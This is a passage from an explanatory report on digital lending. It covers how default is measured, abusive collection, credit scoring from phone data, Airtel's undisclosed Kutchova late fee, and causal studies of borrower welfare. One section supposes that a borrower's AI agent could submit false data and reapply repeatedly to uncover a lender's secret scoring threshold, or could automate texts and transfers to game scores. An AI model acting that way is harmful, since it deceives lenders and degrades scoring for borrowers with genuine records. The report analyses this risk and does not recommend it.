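| At least one loan in default in 12 months | All Kenyan borrowers | 2024 | 46% | Spriggs and Kipkemboi |
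| Share of money lent that lenders wrote off | Digital loans | 2024 | 30–40% | Capital FM |

Mixing these definitions leads to serious errors. Kim and Duvendack compare the 50.9% for mobile loans from banks with an average of 10.7% for all borrowers, which makes mobile borrowers look almost five times as likely to default. But 10.7% is the share who paid nothing, and it is lower than the rate for every type of lender they list, including savings cooperatives at 16%, so the rates by lender must use a broader definition, almost certainly one that includes late payment. On that definition, the average for all borrowers in 2021 was about 56%. The 46.3% for app loans, quoted in the first section, should also be read as including borrowers who were behind on a payment, not only those who never paid.

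The trend between 2021 and 2024 also depends on the definition of default. The share of borrowers who paid nothing rose by more than half, while the share with any kind of repayment problem fell slightly, from about 56% to 54%. Capital FM links the rise in complete default to the growth of digital lending. That may explain part of the rise, but the figure covers all loans, and the government launched the Hustler Fund between the two surveys. By 2024, 28% of the population had borrowed from it.

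The 86% comes from a survey of people who borrow very often, and more loans mean more chances to be late. Suppose someone takes 29 loans a year and has a one-in-15 chance of paying each one late. The chance of paying all 29 on time is (14/15)²⁹, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one late payment is about 86%. Real late payments are less evenly spread, and borrowers who struggled reported about six late or part-paid loans each. Still, a very high share of borrowers can have a late loan even when most loans are repaid on time.

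The industry estimate is also doubtful because lenders' fees are too low to cover the losses it implies. According to the estimate, lenders wrote off KSh 54 billion to 72 billion of the KSh 180 billion they lent in 2024, or 30% to 40%. A lender that never recovers 30% of its money has to charge the borrowers who repay a fee of 43% to break even. If it loses 40%, the fee has to be 67%. Lenders typically charge 5% to 22% for a single loan. Late penalties would cover some of the gap, but the estimate probably also includes loans that borrowers eventually repaid.

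### Signs of distress, and of benefit

Default rates also don't capture the hardship of people who repay. Among Kenyans who took steps to deal with their debts, 63.0% of women and 57.1% of men spent less on food, the most common step, according to the Central Bank of Kenya. About a fifth sold or gave up belongings. Spriggs and Kipkemboi found that repayments took up 34% of the average Kenyan borrower's household income.

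More than half of the Kenyan digital borrowers in Spriggs and Kipkemboi's survey said the loans had helped with both urgent needs and their long-term situation. But 89% of Kenyan borrowers with digital loans had fallen behind on some loan, compared with 82% of other Kenyan borrowers. Spriggs and Kipkemboi point out that their survey cannot show whether digital loans cause arrears or whether people already in arrears turn to digital loans. Separating the two requires causal studies, which a later section covers.

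### How common the abuse is

In the same phone survey, 19% of Kenyan borrowers said that a lender had harassed them, which is the nearest thing to a measure of how common abusive collection is. The margin of sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, based on a little over 500 Kenyan respondents. There is more uncertainty about what the question covered, because the published results don't define harassment. The 19% may include people who simply received too many reminders. The results also don't show how many lenders contacted a third party.

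Only 14% of the Kenyan borrowers had taken a loan from an independent app in the previous year, a smaller share than reported harassment. Loan apps therefore can't account for all of the harassment, unless many respondents were describing older loans. Banks, phone companies or informal moneylenders may have been responsible for the rest.

The national survey lists 34.9% for unethical practices and 22.3% for hidden charges under "digital apps", but it doesn't state what these are percentages of. The same table lists 62.7% for unethical practices by traditional microfinance institutions, although only 7.1% of their account holders reported poor service. Those two results are hard to reconcile if both describe all customers, so the 34.9% is not safe to use as the share of app borrowers who suffered abuse.

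The interview studies cannot show how common these experiences are. Almost half of Kim and Duvendack's participants felt harassed by daily calls and messages, but the researchers recruited people through other participants, who tend to know others with similar experiences. The study of 17 Kenyans deliberately recruited people who had experienced or witnessed harm involving technology. Munyendo and colleagues warn against generalising from their counts. These studies are good evidence that particular practices happened and of how they affected people, which was the studies' purpose.

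Complaints are also a poor measure of harm, because many victims don't complain. *Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* describes an 86-year-old farmer who had never told his family that he had lost money to fraud. A student who paid a fee for a fake loan didn't report it because she thought her phone company couldn't get the money back. Ramesh and colleagues found that borrowers blamed themselves for abuse and felt too ashamed to seek help. A rise in complaints can also mean that people have found somewhere to complain. Kenya's data commissioner told Context that she was her office's only employee when she started, about a year before the article appeared.

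The surveys also miss some of the worst-affected people. Spriggs and Kipkemboi interviewed recent borrowers, and they acknowledge that this may leave out defaulters whom lenders had reported to a credit reference bureau and who could no longer get a loan. Their sample also leaves out people who have never borrowed but have had calls about someone else's debt. A survey of ordinary phone users could find those people by asking whether a lender had ever contacted them about a loan that wasn't theirs.

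## What studies of phone-data credit scoring found

Lenders say they collect so much of a borrower's data because it predicts who will repay. Research supports the claim, but the predictions are only modestly accurate. In the best-known study, phone records predicted repayment better than credit bureau files did. But if a lender had used the phone records to reject half its applicants, most of the people it rejected would have repaid.

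### From phone records to a loan

To build a score, a lender searches past borrowers' records for earlier behaviour that distinguishes those who repaid from those who didn't. Suppose the resulting score starts at 40 points, adds 3 for each of the past 12 weeks in which the applicant received money in her mobile-money account, and subtracts 15 for each late loan on her record. The market trader received money in 10 of the 12 weeks and has one late loan, so she scores 40 + 30 − 15 = 55.

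The lender then needs a minimum score. If it charges a 10% fee and loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, it breaks even when 0.10p = 1 − p, where p is the chance of repayment. That gives p = 1/1.1, or about 91%. If 91% of past borrowers with 60 points repaid, the lender sets the minimum at 60 and refuses the trader. A lender that charges 20% breaks even at about 83%, so it can accept riskier applicants.

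The model predicts whether a borrower will repay but doesn't measure whether the loan leaves them better off. A woman who repays by cutting back on food counts as a success and may qualify for a larger loan next time.

### How well phone data predict repayment

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied 7,068 customers of a phone company in South America. The company had moved them from prepaid to monthly billing, which gave each about $30 of credit a month, and 11% defaulted. The test was unusually informative because the company had screened these customers loosely. A lender that screens strictly never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

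The records covered the time, length and location of calls and texts, but not their content or any mobile-money payments. The researchers counted these events in many ways, for example by hour or by contact, and calculated averages, trends, variation and repeating cycles. This produced about 5,500 indicators. A monthly cycle in phone use, for instance, may mean the customer earns a salary. The researchers left out the identity of each customer's contacts because they were reluctant to let friends affect a customer's chances of getting a loan.

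No single indicator had a correlation with repayment stronger than 0.16, but combining them predicted repayment better. The usual measure of a credit-scoring model is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Among customers with credit bureau files, the phone models scored 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models that used the files. The phone models worked about as well for customers without files. Even in the most conservative phone model, the riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth.

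If a lender had accepted only the half of customers with credit bureau files who scored as safer, its default rate would have been 8.3% using phone data and 9.7% using bureau data. If the default rate for the whole group was close to 11%, about 14% of the customers refused using phone data would have defaulted and the other 86% would have repaid.

The highest AUC figures also partly reflect the period the data came from. When the researchers trained one standard model on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Models that compared only customers who had switched in the same week started at 0.62 to 0.63 and stayed close to that. It is unclear how far the results apply to cash loans, since these customers risked losing their phone service if they didn't pay. Grissen worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a credit-scoring company, while it was collecting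 the data.

### What credit bureau records add

Adding bureau records to the phone data improved the South American predictions only slightly, but the records helped a Mexican online lender considerably. *The Role of Credit Reports in Digital Lending* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) examined 11,961 of its first loans, of about $75 to $150 at annual rates of up to 478.8%. The lender began checking first-time applicants' bureau records on 1 November 2018. The study compared loans from just before and just after that date, a method called regression discontinuity.

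Before the change, 58.8% of borrowers repaid. The checks raised this by 5.8 to 7.8 percentage points, which is the 10% to 13% improvement the paper reports. Anything else that changed at the lender on the same day could also have contributed. The researchers repeated the analysis with other start dates, and the true date produced a larger jump than about 98% of them. But the result was less certain after they corrected for how many days they included before and after the start date.

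Approved borrowers had higher incomes after the change and asked for larger loans, but the number of loans didn't rise significantly. So the lender doesn't seem to have used the records to find reliable poor applicants it had been refusing. Burlando and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, so they couldn't tell who lost access.

### Loan limits as incentives

*Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (Carlson, 2018) studied how the prospect of larger loans affects repayment, using records of 340,000 loans to 85,000 customers of an African app lender. The lender calculated credit scores from call records, mobile-money transactions, social media accounts and text notifications. For a time, applicants who scored above a threshold got $10, while those below it could apply for less. Borrowers who paid on time moved up a "loan ladder" to a maximum of $500. Those who paid late stayed at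 the same level or moved down, and those who defaulted could never borrow from the lender again. First loans averaged under $10, fifth loans $25 and tenth loans $45.

Small first loans are a cheap way to find out who repays. About 14% of first loans ended in default, and the typical fee was 8%. Ignoring partial repayments and running costs, the lender collected about $6.90 in fees and lost $14 on every $100 of first loans. On repeat loans, which had a 6% default rate and a typical fee of 11%, it collected about $10.30 and lost $6 per $100.

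Changes in the lender's rules allowed Carlson to test the effect of loan size. New borrowers who received a larger first loan were more likely to default on it. Repeat borrowers who received a larger increase were less likely to default, apparently because it led them to expect an even larger next loan. *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?*, a later journal article, reports the same contrast. However, raising loan sizes more steeply from one loan to the next increased the share of borrowers who eventually defaulted, so it postponed defaults rather than preventing them.

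The lender's results look very different depending on whether one counts loans or people. Only 9% of loans ended in default, but 50% of borrowers eventually defaulted. (Nine per cent of 340,000 loans is about 31,000 defaults, or 36% of the borrowers, so the 50% presumably includes later loans.)

A higher limit therefore doesn't mean the lender has checked whether the borrower can afford more, though borrowers may act as if it does. *Essays in financial innovation and development*, an MIT thesis that includes the loan-ladder research, found that borrowers almost always took the largest amount on offer.

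### Secrecy and gaming

Carlson's lender kept its scores and the details of its ladder secret, and told borrowers only that they had to pay on time to qualify for larger loans. Lenders have a good reason for secrecy. If the market trader knew the points system, she could ask her sister to send her KSh 50 in each week when no other money came in. Two such payments would raise her score from 55 to 61, above the threshold, without making her any better able to repay. If many applicants did this, regular income would stop predicting repayment.

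Keeping the scoring rules secret doesn't stop a determined fraudster, though. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from correcting mistakes. Suppose the late loan on the trader's record is an error. Without it she would score 70 and qualify, but if the lender tells her only that her application failed, she has no reason to check her record. She also can't find out how to improve her chances. Some ways of raising a score are good for the borrower. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five main reasons people gave for saving in mobile-money accounts was to qualify for larger digital loans. Those savings could also help them repay.

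### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured what a lender would lose by disclosing its credit-scoring rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people up to KSh 1,000 a week if their phone use matched a target, such as a high earner's.

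First, the researchers paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how hard each was to fake. They assumed that changing a behaviour from its usual level x₀ to a new level x costs the person ½c(x − x₀)², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β for each extra unit, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by β/c. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate in their online appendix that c is 0.03 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of one US cent per unit would lead to roughly 30 extra texts, two extra calls made or one extra call received in a week.

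The researchers then compared a standard rule, which assumes that people will keep behaving as before, with a "strategy-robust" rule, which uses the estimates of c to predict how people will respond. The strategy-robust rule usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake. Some participants learned only the target, while others saw the complete formula and had a calculator to work out their earnings.

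Participants who didn't know the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who had seen the formula. Disclosure raised the standard rule's typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64 per payment. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3%, to $4.13. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported this increase as about 8%.

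In this experiment, secrecy protected the rule's accuracy, but a better-designed rule avoided more than half of the accuracy loss from disclosure. The participants also received far more information than a refused applicant needs. Telling the trader about the late loan on her record would reveal only a small part of the formula, so it should reduce accuracy less, unless applicants compare the explanations they receive.

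The result may not apply well to lending. The rules predicted traits such as income and intelligence, not repayment, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in those two traits. Each rule also used at most three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen, while real scoring models can use thousands.

A robust rule could also be worse for privacy. The behaviour with the highest estimated c was the share of time people spent near the researchers' office, which the app could measure only by tracking their location. This ranking is rough because the behaviours have different units. A lender that wants data applicants can't fake might therefore want the kind of data that Google restricts.

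### Bias in scoring

A model can be fairly accurate overall and still wrongly refuse some groups more often than others. This may happen because it is trained on the lender's existing customers. More than two-thirds of the borrowers in Carlson's study were men, and over half of those surveyed had university degrees. A model trained on them would be based on less data about people like the market trader.

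Lenders may be able to reduce such errors. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) used data from a delivery app to predict creditworthiness for a Mexican lender. Dividing the model by gender made credit allocation fairer without much effect on accuracy. But this requires the lender to use the applicant's gender in its decision, which may be illegal in some places.

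Credit bureau records don't necessarily make lending fairer. After the Mexican lender studied by Burlando and colleagues began using them, women's share of approved loans fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, although this could be due to chance. The shift in lending from poorer people to higher earners was clearer, though it might reflect real differences in repayment.

A rule that is easy to game can introduce another bias, because it favours people who are good at gaming it. In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th percentile.

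None of these studies compares how often a Kenyan lender wrongly refuses men and women, or richer and poorer applicants. Kevin Mutiso, the lenders' association chair, argues in his allAfrica article that lenders should demand error rates for each customer group from the companies that sell them scoring systems. He also wants the strictest rules to exempt simple, explainable scorecards. That would reduce his members' costs, but these scorecards can be biased too.

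### What refused applicants learn

Mutiso wants every borrower to get clear reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct their data, and human review on request. He says credit bureaus blacklisted millions of Kenyans over mobile loans, many of them for less than KSh 500, so an old and very small debt could cause a refusal.

Kenya's Data Protection Act, as passed in 2019, already gives people some rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. The organisation must notify the person in writing, and she can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that doesn't rely on software alone. To make a good case, she needs to know what counted against her.

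The EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Its AI Act also classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires that such systems be documented, tested for bias and open to human intervention. Mutiso wrote that these requirements began in August 2026, but an amendment had already postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

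An accurate explanation can still be useless to the borrower. A lender using a model with 5,500 indicators might refuse the trader partly because the length of her calls varies too much from week to week. She couldn't easily check this, and changing it wouldn't make her better able to repay. She could dispute a reason such as "Your record shows a late loan in March." A lender that can't give reasons of that kind may need a simpler model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

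### When the borrower has an AI agent

The participants in the Kenyan experiment responded to the rules on their own, without AI agents. A borrower's agent could make a lender's rule harder to keep secret, even if it never faked anything. One applicant learns little from a single refusal, but a company whose agents handle thousands of applications could compare the results and work out much of the rule. An agent willing to submit false data could learn faster. If it could change one number and reapply each time, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow a threshold to about a thousandth of the original range.

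Agents could also make gaming easier. People change their behaviour by β/c, so an agent that halves c doubles that change. Texts and small money transfers would be especially easy to automate. A rule designed to withstand gaming by people might therefore fail against agents, and the lender would have to measure c again. If the lender responded by giving less weight to regular mobile-money income, it would harm traders who have no agent and whose records are genuine.

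Contesting a score can make the prediction more accurate. The trader's agent could ask for the reason behind her score, compare it with her payment messages, and request a correction to the record of the late loan. Her score would then rise to 70 because the lender had better information. The sister's two payments would also get the trader the loan, but they would make the lender's information worse.

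Raising the score could still hurt the borrower. In Carlson's study, a larger first loan increased the risk of default, and a borrower who defaulted could never borrow from that lender again. If the trader's agent aims for the highest possible limit, it could get her a loan she is less likely to repay.

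## What causal studies found about fees, speed and welfare

A lender's records show who repaid a loan, but not how those borrowers would have fared without it. To find out, economists have studied a handful of lenders, either comparing customers just above and just below a credit-score cut-off or having the lender approve applicants at random. On average, they found that access to small digital loans brought some modest benefits and no clear harm. But they also found that one lender charged five times its published late fee, that a lesson about loan costs led people to borrow more, and that borrowers were less likely to repay loans that arrived quickly.

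### What a Kutchova loan cost

Kutchova is a loan that customers of Airtel, Malawi's largest phone company, take out through their mobile-money accounts. Airtel relaunched it in July 2019 after a break, with a local bank supplying the money. Most eligible customers could borrow only 1,000 kwacha (about $1.40), enough for a kilogram of maize flour in the capital. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) used Airtel's records of about 55,600 loans to calculate what borrowers actually paid.

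| When the borrower repays 1,000 kwacha | Amount due | Amount due under the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Just after the deadline | 1,225 | 1,125 |
| 15 days after the deadline | 1,325 | 1,150 |

The facilitation fee is 10%. A borrower who misses the deadline owes another 12.5%, and one who still hasn't paid 15 days later owes a further 10%. (The first section, following the review by Robinson and colleagues, said the 12.5% late fee could be charged up to three times, but the loan records show that late fees stopped at 22.5%.) Withdrawing the loan in cash costs another 8%. A 1,000-kwacha loan can therefore cost up to 405 kwacha after a month.

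New borrowers had no way to learn the real late fee in advance. The published terms gave it as 2.5% for every 15 days, up to three times, and the phone menu for requesting a loan didn't mention late fees at all. The actual fee was 12.5%, which borrowers first saw in a text message that Airtel sent 22 hours before the deadline. Even the researchers, who were working with Airtel, discovered it only when they analysed the company's loan records. It seems to have combined the published 2.5% penalty with a second facilitation fee of 10%.

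An AI agent that compared loans by their published terms would have made the same mistake. It could have found the real fee only in the text message or in records of what earlier borrowers had paid.

The undisclosed charge kept the loans profitable. Borrowers repaid 38% of loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% in part and 11% not at all. The lender got back about 105 kwacha for every 100 it lent. In a 2021 draft of the same paper, the researchers calculated that the lender would have lost money at the published late fee, and a rough check supports this. Late payers repaid an average of 127 kwacha per 100 borrowed, but they would have owed about 114 under the published terms. The lender would then have collected about 6 kwacha less per 100 lent across all loans, leaving it with a small loss.

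A lender in this position earns most from customers who have the money but don't pay on time. A Kutchova loan taken out at 1:04 p.m. is due at 1:04 p.m. 15 days later. If the borrower hasn't paid by then, Airtel adds a late fee and starts automatically collecting the debt from her mobile-money account. About a fifth of late loans were settled within a day of the deadline, which the researchers take to mean that the money was already in the account. The late fee on a 1,000-kwacha loan was 125 kwacha. An AI agent acting for the borrower, with permission to make only that payment, could have saved her the fee.

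It could have done less for most of the others. In more than half of late loans, the borrower's account didn't hold enough money on the due date, but the borrower later repaid in full. Nearly half of all borrowers paid late fees at least twice, although by the second time they should have received a text stating the real fee.

The people who paid the most in late fees tended to be younger and better educated than other customers with the same credit limit, and they weren't the poorest. Among those who borrowed, customers with higher credit scores also paid somewhat more in late fees. The researchers suspect that the scoring firm was trying to predict repayment, but a model trained on these loans to predict profit would favour people who can pay and often pay late.

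### Why explaining the costs didn't reduce default

Many Kutchova borrowers didn't know the basic terms. Only 29% could state the fee, 47% knew when the loan was due, and 46% knew there was a charge for paying late. Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether telling people the terms would help, in a study of 26,467 customers who had just become eligible for loans.

The researchers divided the customers at random into four groups. One group received an automated phone call of about 15 minutes, in which a shopkeeper decides how to pay for new stock, followed by three text messages about the loan terms. The call covered the fee, the deadline, late fees and the possibility of Airtel reporting a default to a credit bureau. It also suggested using savings or asking relatives instead of taking the loan. Another group received only the text messages. A third received a three-minute call that mentioned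 Kutchova without explaining it, to test whether a reminder alone would affect borrowing. The fourth received nothing. Anyone who stayed on the line for either call earned 500 kwacha in phone credit, and about half of those invited took part.

The long call improved customers' knowledge. In a survey two to three months later, the share who knew the 10% fee was 17.9 percentage points higher than the 29.6% in the group that received nothing. But customers assigned to the call also borrowed more. Over nine months, the share who took at least one loan was 1.9 points higher, on a base of 40.6%, and the total borrowed was about 9% higher. They repaid 1.6 points more of their loans on time, though this could easily be due to chance. They were also 1.6 points more likely to have defaulted on their last loan, on a base of 19.7%, because more loans meant more chances to default. The 2021 draft reported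 slightly different results, with a small improvement in repayment and a 1.7-point rise in default among first-time customers.

The effects are small, and the evidence for them is not very strong. By chance, the customers assigned to the long call had already been borrowing more before the call. That gap was 1.9 points, the same size as the effect the researchers later found. They adjusted for it, but after they also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, the effects on borrowing and default were borderline statistically significant.

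The call also understated the cost of the loan. The researchers wrote the script from Airtel's published terms, so it gave the late fee as 2.5%, and some people may have borrowed more as a result. The researchers think this is unlikely, since most customers hadn't known that a late fee existed. But someone who had never thought about late fees might still find 2.5% reassuring. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have responded to the real price.

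Still, the customers' answers suggest a simpler explanation. About 65% of those who completed the call said it made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought, and 10% said the opposite. Customers also had few cheap alternatives. Village savings groups charged about 21% for loans of around two months, and moneylenders about 36%. The researchers contrast their result with an American experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, in which information about the cost of payday loans reduced borrowing.

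The text messages alone had no clear effect on knowledge, borrowing or repayment. Airtel's own reminder may have worked better, because many borrowers repaid the day before the deadline, soon after receiving it. The reminder stated an exact deadline and a penalty while borrowers still had time to repay and avoid the penalty.

It is unclear how much the extra defaults hurt borrowers. Airtel warned late payers that it would report them to a credit bureau, but it told the researchers it hadn't reported anyone. The main penalty was losing access to further Kutchova loans, which some borrowers may have reasonably accepted. In Kenya, where lenders do report defaults, the same increase in defaults could hurt borrowers more.

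A conversation with an AI agent would resemble the long call more than the text messages. An agent that explained a loan clearly and patiently could make the loan more attractive, even if the explanation was completely accurate and mentioned the alternatives.

### Speed and default

Kutchova customers normally took about 1,000 loans a week. On 23 July 2019 they took more than 2,000 in one day, and almost 1,000 more the next day. The researchers attribute the surge to a marketing campaign by Airtel, probably a mass text message. Borrowers repaid these loans unusually badly, and according to the 2021 draft the lender lost about 10% on them. But people who respond to an advertisement may differ from people who seek out a loan, so the poor repayment doesn't prove that borrowing on impulse causes default.

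In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) found a better test in the records of a Mexican online lender, apparently the same one whose use of credit bureau records they also studied. The lender's website promised loans in "minutes", but staff sent approved loans to the bank in batches, two to four times a day at no fixed time.

If a batch leaves at 2 p.m., an applicant whose loan is ready at 1:55 gets her money almost immediately, while one whose loan is ready at 2:05 waits for the next batch, perhaps until the following morning. Neither knows the batches exist, so which of them waits is close to chance. The researchers used this near-random difference in timing to compare 11,512 loans.

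Just missing a batch added an average of 9.8 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it. The delay also raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points. About 27% of the loans ended in default, so the delay reduced default by about a fifth.

A simple comparison of fast and slow loans would have given the opposite answer, because borrowers who waited longer repaid less often. People who make mistakes on an application may wait longer while the lender corrects the errors, and they may also be less likely to repay. Using the batches separates the effect of waiting from the reasons some people wait. One limitation is that the lender didn't record each batch's cutoff time, so the researchers had to estimate it.

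It is less clear why the delay helped. Very few borrowers cancelled while they waited, so the delay didn't work by screening out the riskiest ones. The effect came mainly from married borrowers whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day. Burlando and colleagues suggest that waiting overnight gave them time to discuss the loan with their spouse, or to drop a plan such as gambling with the money. This explanation fits the data, but the lender's records can't confirm it.

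Better repayment also doesn't mean borrowers were better off. If the market trader needs stock by evening, a loan that arrives the next morning could cost her a day's sales, even if she repays it on time. Borrowers in the study also didn't expect the delays. If a lender announced a ten-hour wait, some customers would plan around it and others would go to a faster competitor. Both reactions matter for whether an agent should slow a loan down, which is discussed later.

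The lender's profit per loan rose with the delay, and delayed customers didn't borrow less afterwards, at least in the short run. Lenders compete on speed, but lending quickly was apparently reducing this one's profit.

### Whether access to loans left people better off

Four studies compare people who gained access to digital loans with similar people who didn't, or who gained it later.

| Loan | How the researchers made the comparison | People compared | Main effect of access |
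|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | Just above and below a credit-score cut-off | 4,136 surveyed | 6.3 points less likely to forgo spending after a shock, from about 68% |
| Kutchova, Malawi | Just above and below a credit-score cut-off | 3,996 surveyed | 12 points more likely to be satisfied with their finances, from 55% |
| Loan app, Nigeria | Random approval | 1,618 surveyed | Well-being higher by 0.28 standard deviations |
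| Loan app, Kenya | Random approval, then matching of people who reapplied | 5,023 borrowers and 4,352 refused applicants | Reported income 20.8% higher |

M-Shwari gives every new customer a credit score and refuses loans to those below a cut-off. Customers never see their scores, so people just above and just below the cut-off should be alike in other ways. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) surveyed customers from both groups more than 18 months after they opened their accounts. Nearly 90% had suffered a recent shock, such as an illness, a lost job or a theft. Those just above the cut-off were less likely to have gone without things such as meals, medicine or schooling as a result.

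The loans added to people's other borrowing instead of replacing it, and had no clear effect on savings or assets. The true effect on spending after a shock could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. People below the cut-off could qualify later by saving, and 21% of them had an M-Shwari loan by the time of the survey, so the gap between people above and below the cut-off probably understates the effect of having access at all.

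In Malawi, Brailovskaya and colleagues used the same method. Customers just above the cut-off borrowed only about $2 more over nine months than those just below it, yet they were 12 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their finances. The size of this effect is open to doubt. A broader index covering food, bills and preparation for emergencies didn't improve, and the raw averages for satisfaction were closer together, at 60% and 55%, so the 12-point figure depends partly on how the researchers adjusted for differences in credit scores. Almost nobody used the loans to cope with a shock, which isn't surprising given that the typical shock cost $26.

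*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with an app lender in Nigeria. The lender automatically approved half of the 46,937 applicants in the trial, whatever their credit score, and required the other half to pass the usual credit check. It also varied the size of the first loan at random, from about $3 to $35.

After roughly three months, applicants who would normally have failed the check but were approved automatically had borrowed about $30 more than similar applicants who were not. Their reported well-being was also 0.28 standard deviations higher, mainly because they had fewer symptoms of depression. An improvement of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's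 economic power, and they could rule out large effects in either direction. A larger first loan made no difference to well-being. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same pattern.

The improvement in well-being is surprisingly large. The researchers cite a review in which cash transfers, worth about 11 times as much as the extra borrowing, improved mental health by only about 0.1 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the loans reached people when they asked for money. Another is that borrowers had yet to repay 46% of what they had received when they were surveyed, so many had benefited from the loans before repaying them in full.

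Only 3.4% of the people in the trial were surveyed, because they had to reply to a text message first. Someone who was avoiding calls about a debt might well have ignored the message. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response between the groups, but weighting can't recover the experiences of people who didn't reply.

The most favourable result comes from Kenya. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, studied a lender that had randomly approved some applicants its scoring model would have rejected. The researchers' opinion article for Devex, *Can a $40 loan change a life?*, identifies the lender as Tala. Borrowers reported higher incomes and were 23.5% more likely to have work. Their phone data showed transactions 14.9% larger on average and visits to 9.4% more cities.

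Random approval is a strong design, but the main analysis loses part of its advantage. The lender recorded people's income and phone data when they applied for a loan, so the researchers could measure changes only for those who applied again. People whose first loan went badly had less reason to do so. The comparison group also left out refused applicants whom the lender had approved for a loan in the meantime. This excludes people whose circumstances had improved enough to pass the credit check, which makes the group look worse off.

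The researchers tried to deal with this by matching people on their credit scores and application dates. They also examined data that the app collected automatically, whether or not the person reapplied, and found similar results for transactions and travel. But that analysis leaves out people who deleted the app, and it doesn't cover income. The income figures come from loan applications, where people have a reason to exaggerate.

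The Kenyan study's 20.8% rise in income is hard to reconcile with the Nigerian trial, which ruled out large effects on income. Part of the difference may be real, because the Kenyan study followed some borrowers for longer and found some evidence of larger gains from business loans. But the Nigerian comparison is less prone to bias, and the Kenyan figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

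More recent work has moved towards loans for investment. *Access to Digital Credit for Smallholder Farmers* (2026) describes an experiment in southern Ghana in which digital loans increased investment in farms but had few clear average effects on later outcomes. Some loans came too late for the farmers to invest them, and the results suggest that timing was critical. A delay that helps a borrower reconsider an impulsive purchase could therefore make a farm loan useless.

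Researchers have also begun to study people who have defaulted. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes a randomised trial with borrowers 90 to 150 days late. The trial tested a payment plan and an offer of renewed access to credit for those who repaid.

### How no average harm and severe abuse can both be true

These results and the accounts of threats, lost jobs and calls to relatives in the section on borrowers can both be right, because the studies measure average effects and the accounts describe what happened to particular borrowers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* (2024), which summarises a review of the research, reports that studies designed to isolate the effect of the loans found no harm on average, while surveys and other descriptive work found growing problems with debt stress, hidden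 prices and predatory collection.

The loans in the causal studies were tiny. In half of the studies covered by the review, the average loan was less than $3. Kutchova borrowers paid an average of $1.73 in late fees over about ten months, which is unfair if the lender hid the fee but unlikely to ruin anyone. John Bigingi, the taxi driver whose lender threatened to contact 50 people, had borrowed about $72. Loans have also grown. The average M-Shwari loan in the Kenyan study was about KSh 480, while the average balance at Kenya's licensed digital lenders was more than KSh 16,000 at the end of 2025. That figure includes loans for school fees and equipment, but the early studies still provide little evidence about debts of that size.

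An average can also hide severe harm to a minority. In Malawi, eligibility increased the share of customers who borrowed by 34 percentage points. If one in 20 of those additional borrowers went from being satisfied with their finances to being dissatisfied, satisfaction among all eligible customers would fall by 1.7 points. The study couldn't have detected that change, because its margin of error was about plus or minus 8 points, and modest gains for everyone else would have outweighed it. Among the six million Kenyans who had borrowed digitally by 2017, the same rate of harm would affect 300,000 people.

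The surveys also give very different harms equal weight. A man who loses his job after a lender contacts his friends and family counts as one dissatisfied customer, and so does a woman annoyed about a fee.

These studies probably leave out the worst lenders, because researchers usually need a lender's cooperation and a firm that threatens borrowers' relatives has good reason to refuse. The lenders that took part relied on other penalties, such as credit bureau reports or exclusion from further loans, and the Nigerian one charged no late fee. Neither M-Shwari nor Kutchova used contact lists to score customers. The Kenyan app lender did collect them, and Chen and colleagues counted a longer list as a sign of greater well-being, but nothing in their study suggests that the lender used the lists for debt shaming. Lenders that cooperate can still treat customers badly. Airtel shared its data while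 charging a fee it hadn't published.

The main outcomes in these studies were borrowing, spending, income, savings and how people felt. A depression questionnaire might pick up some of a borrower's distress from debt shaming, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Like the interview studies, it would also miss the effects on third parties, such as the borrower's relatives or employer. If borrowers gain slightly while their relatives receive threats, a study of borrowers alone will show a benefit.

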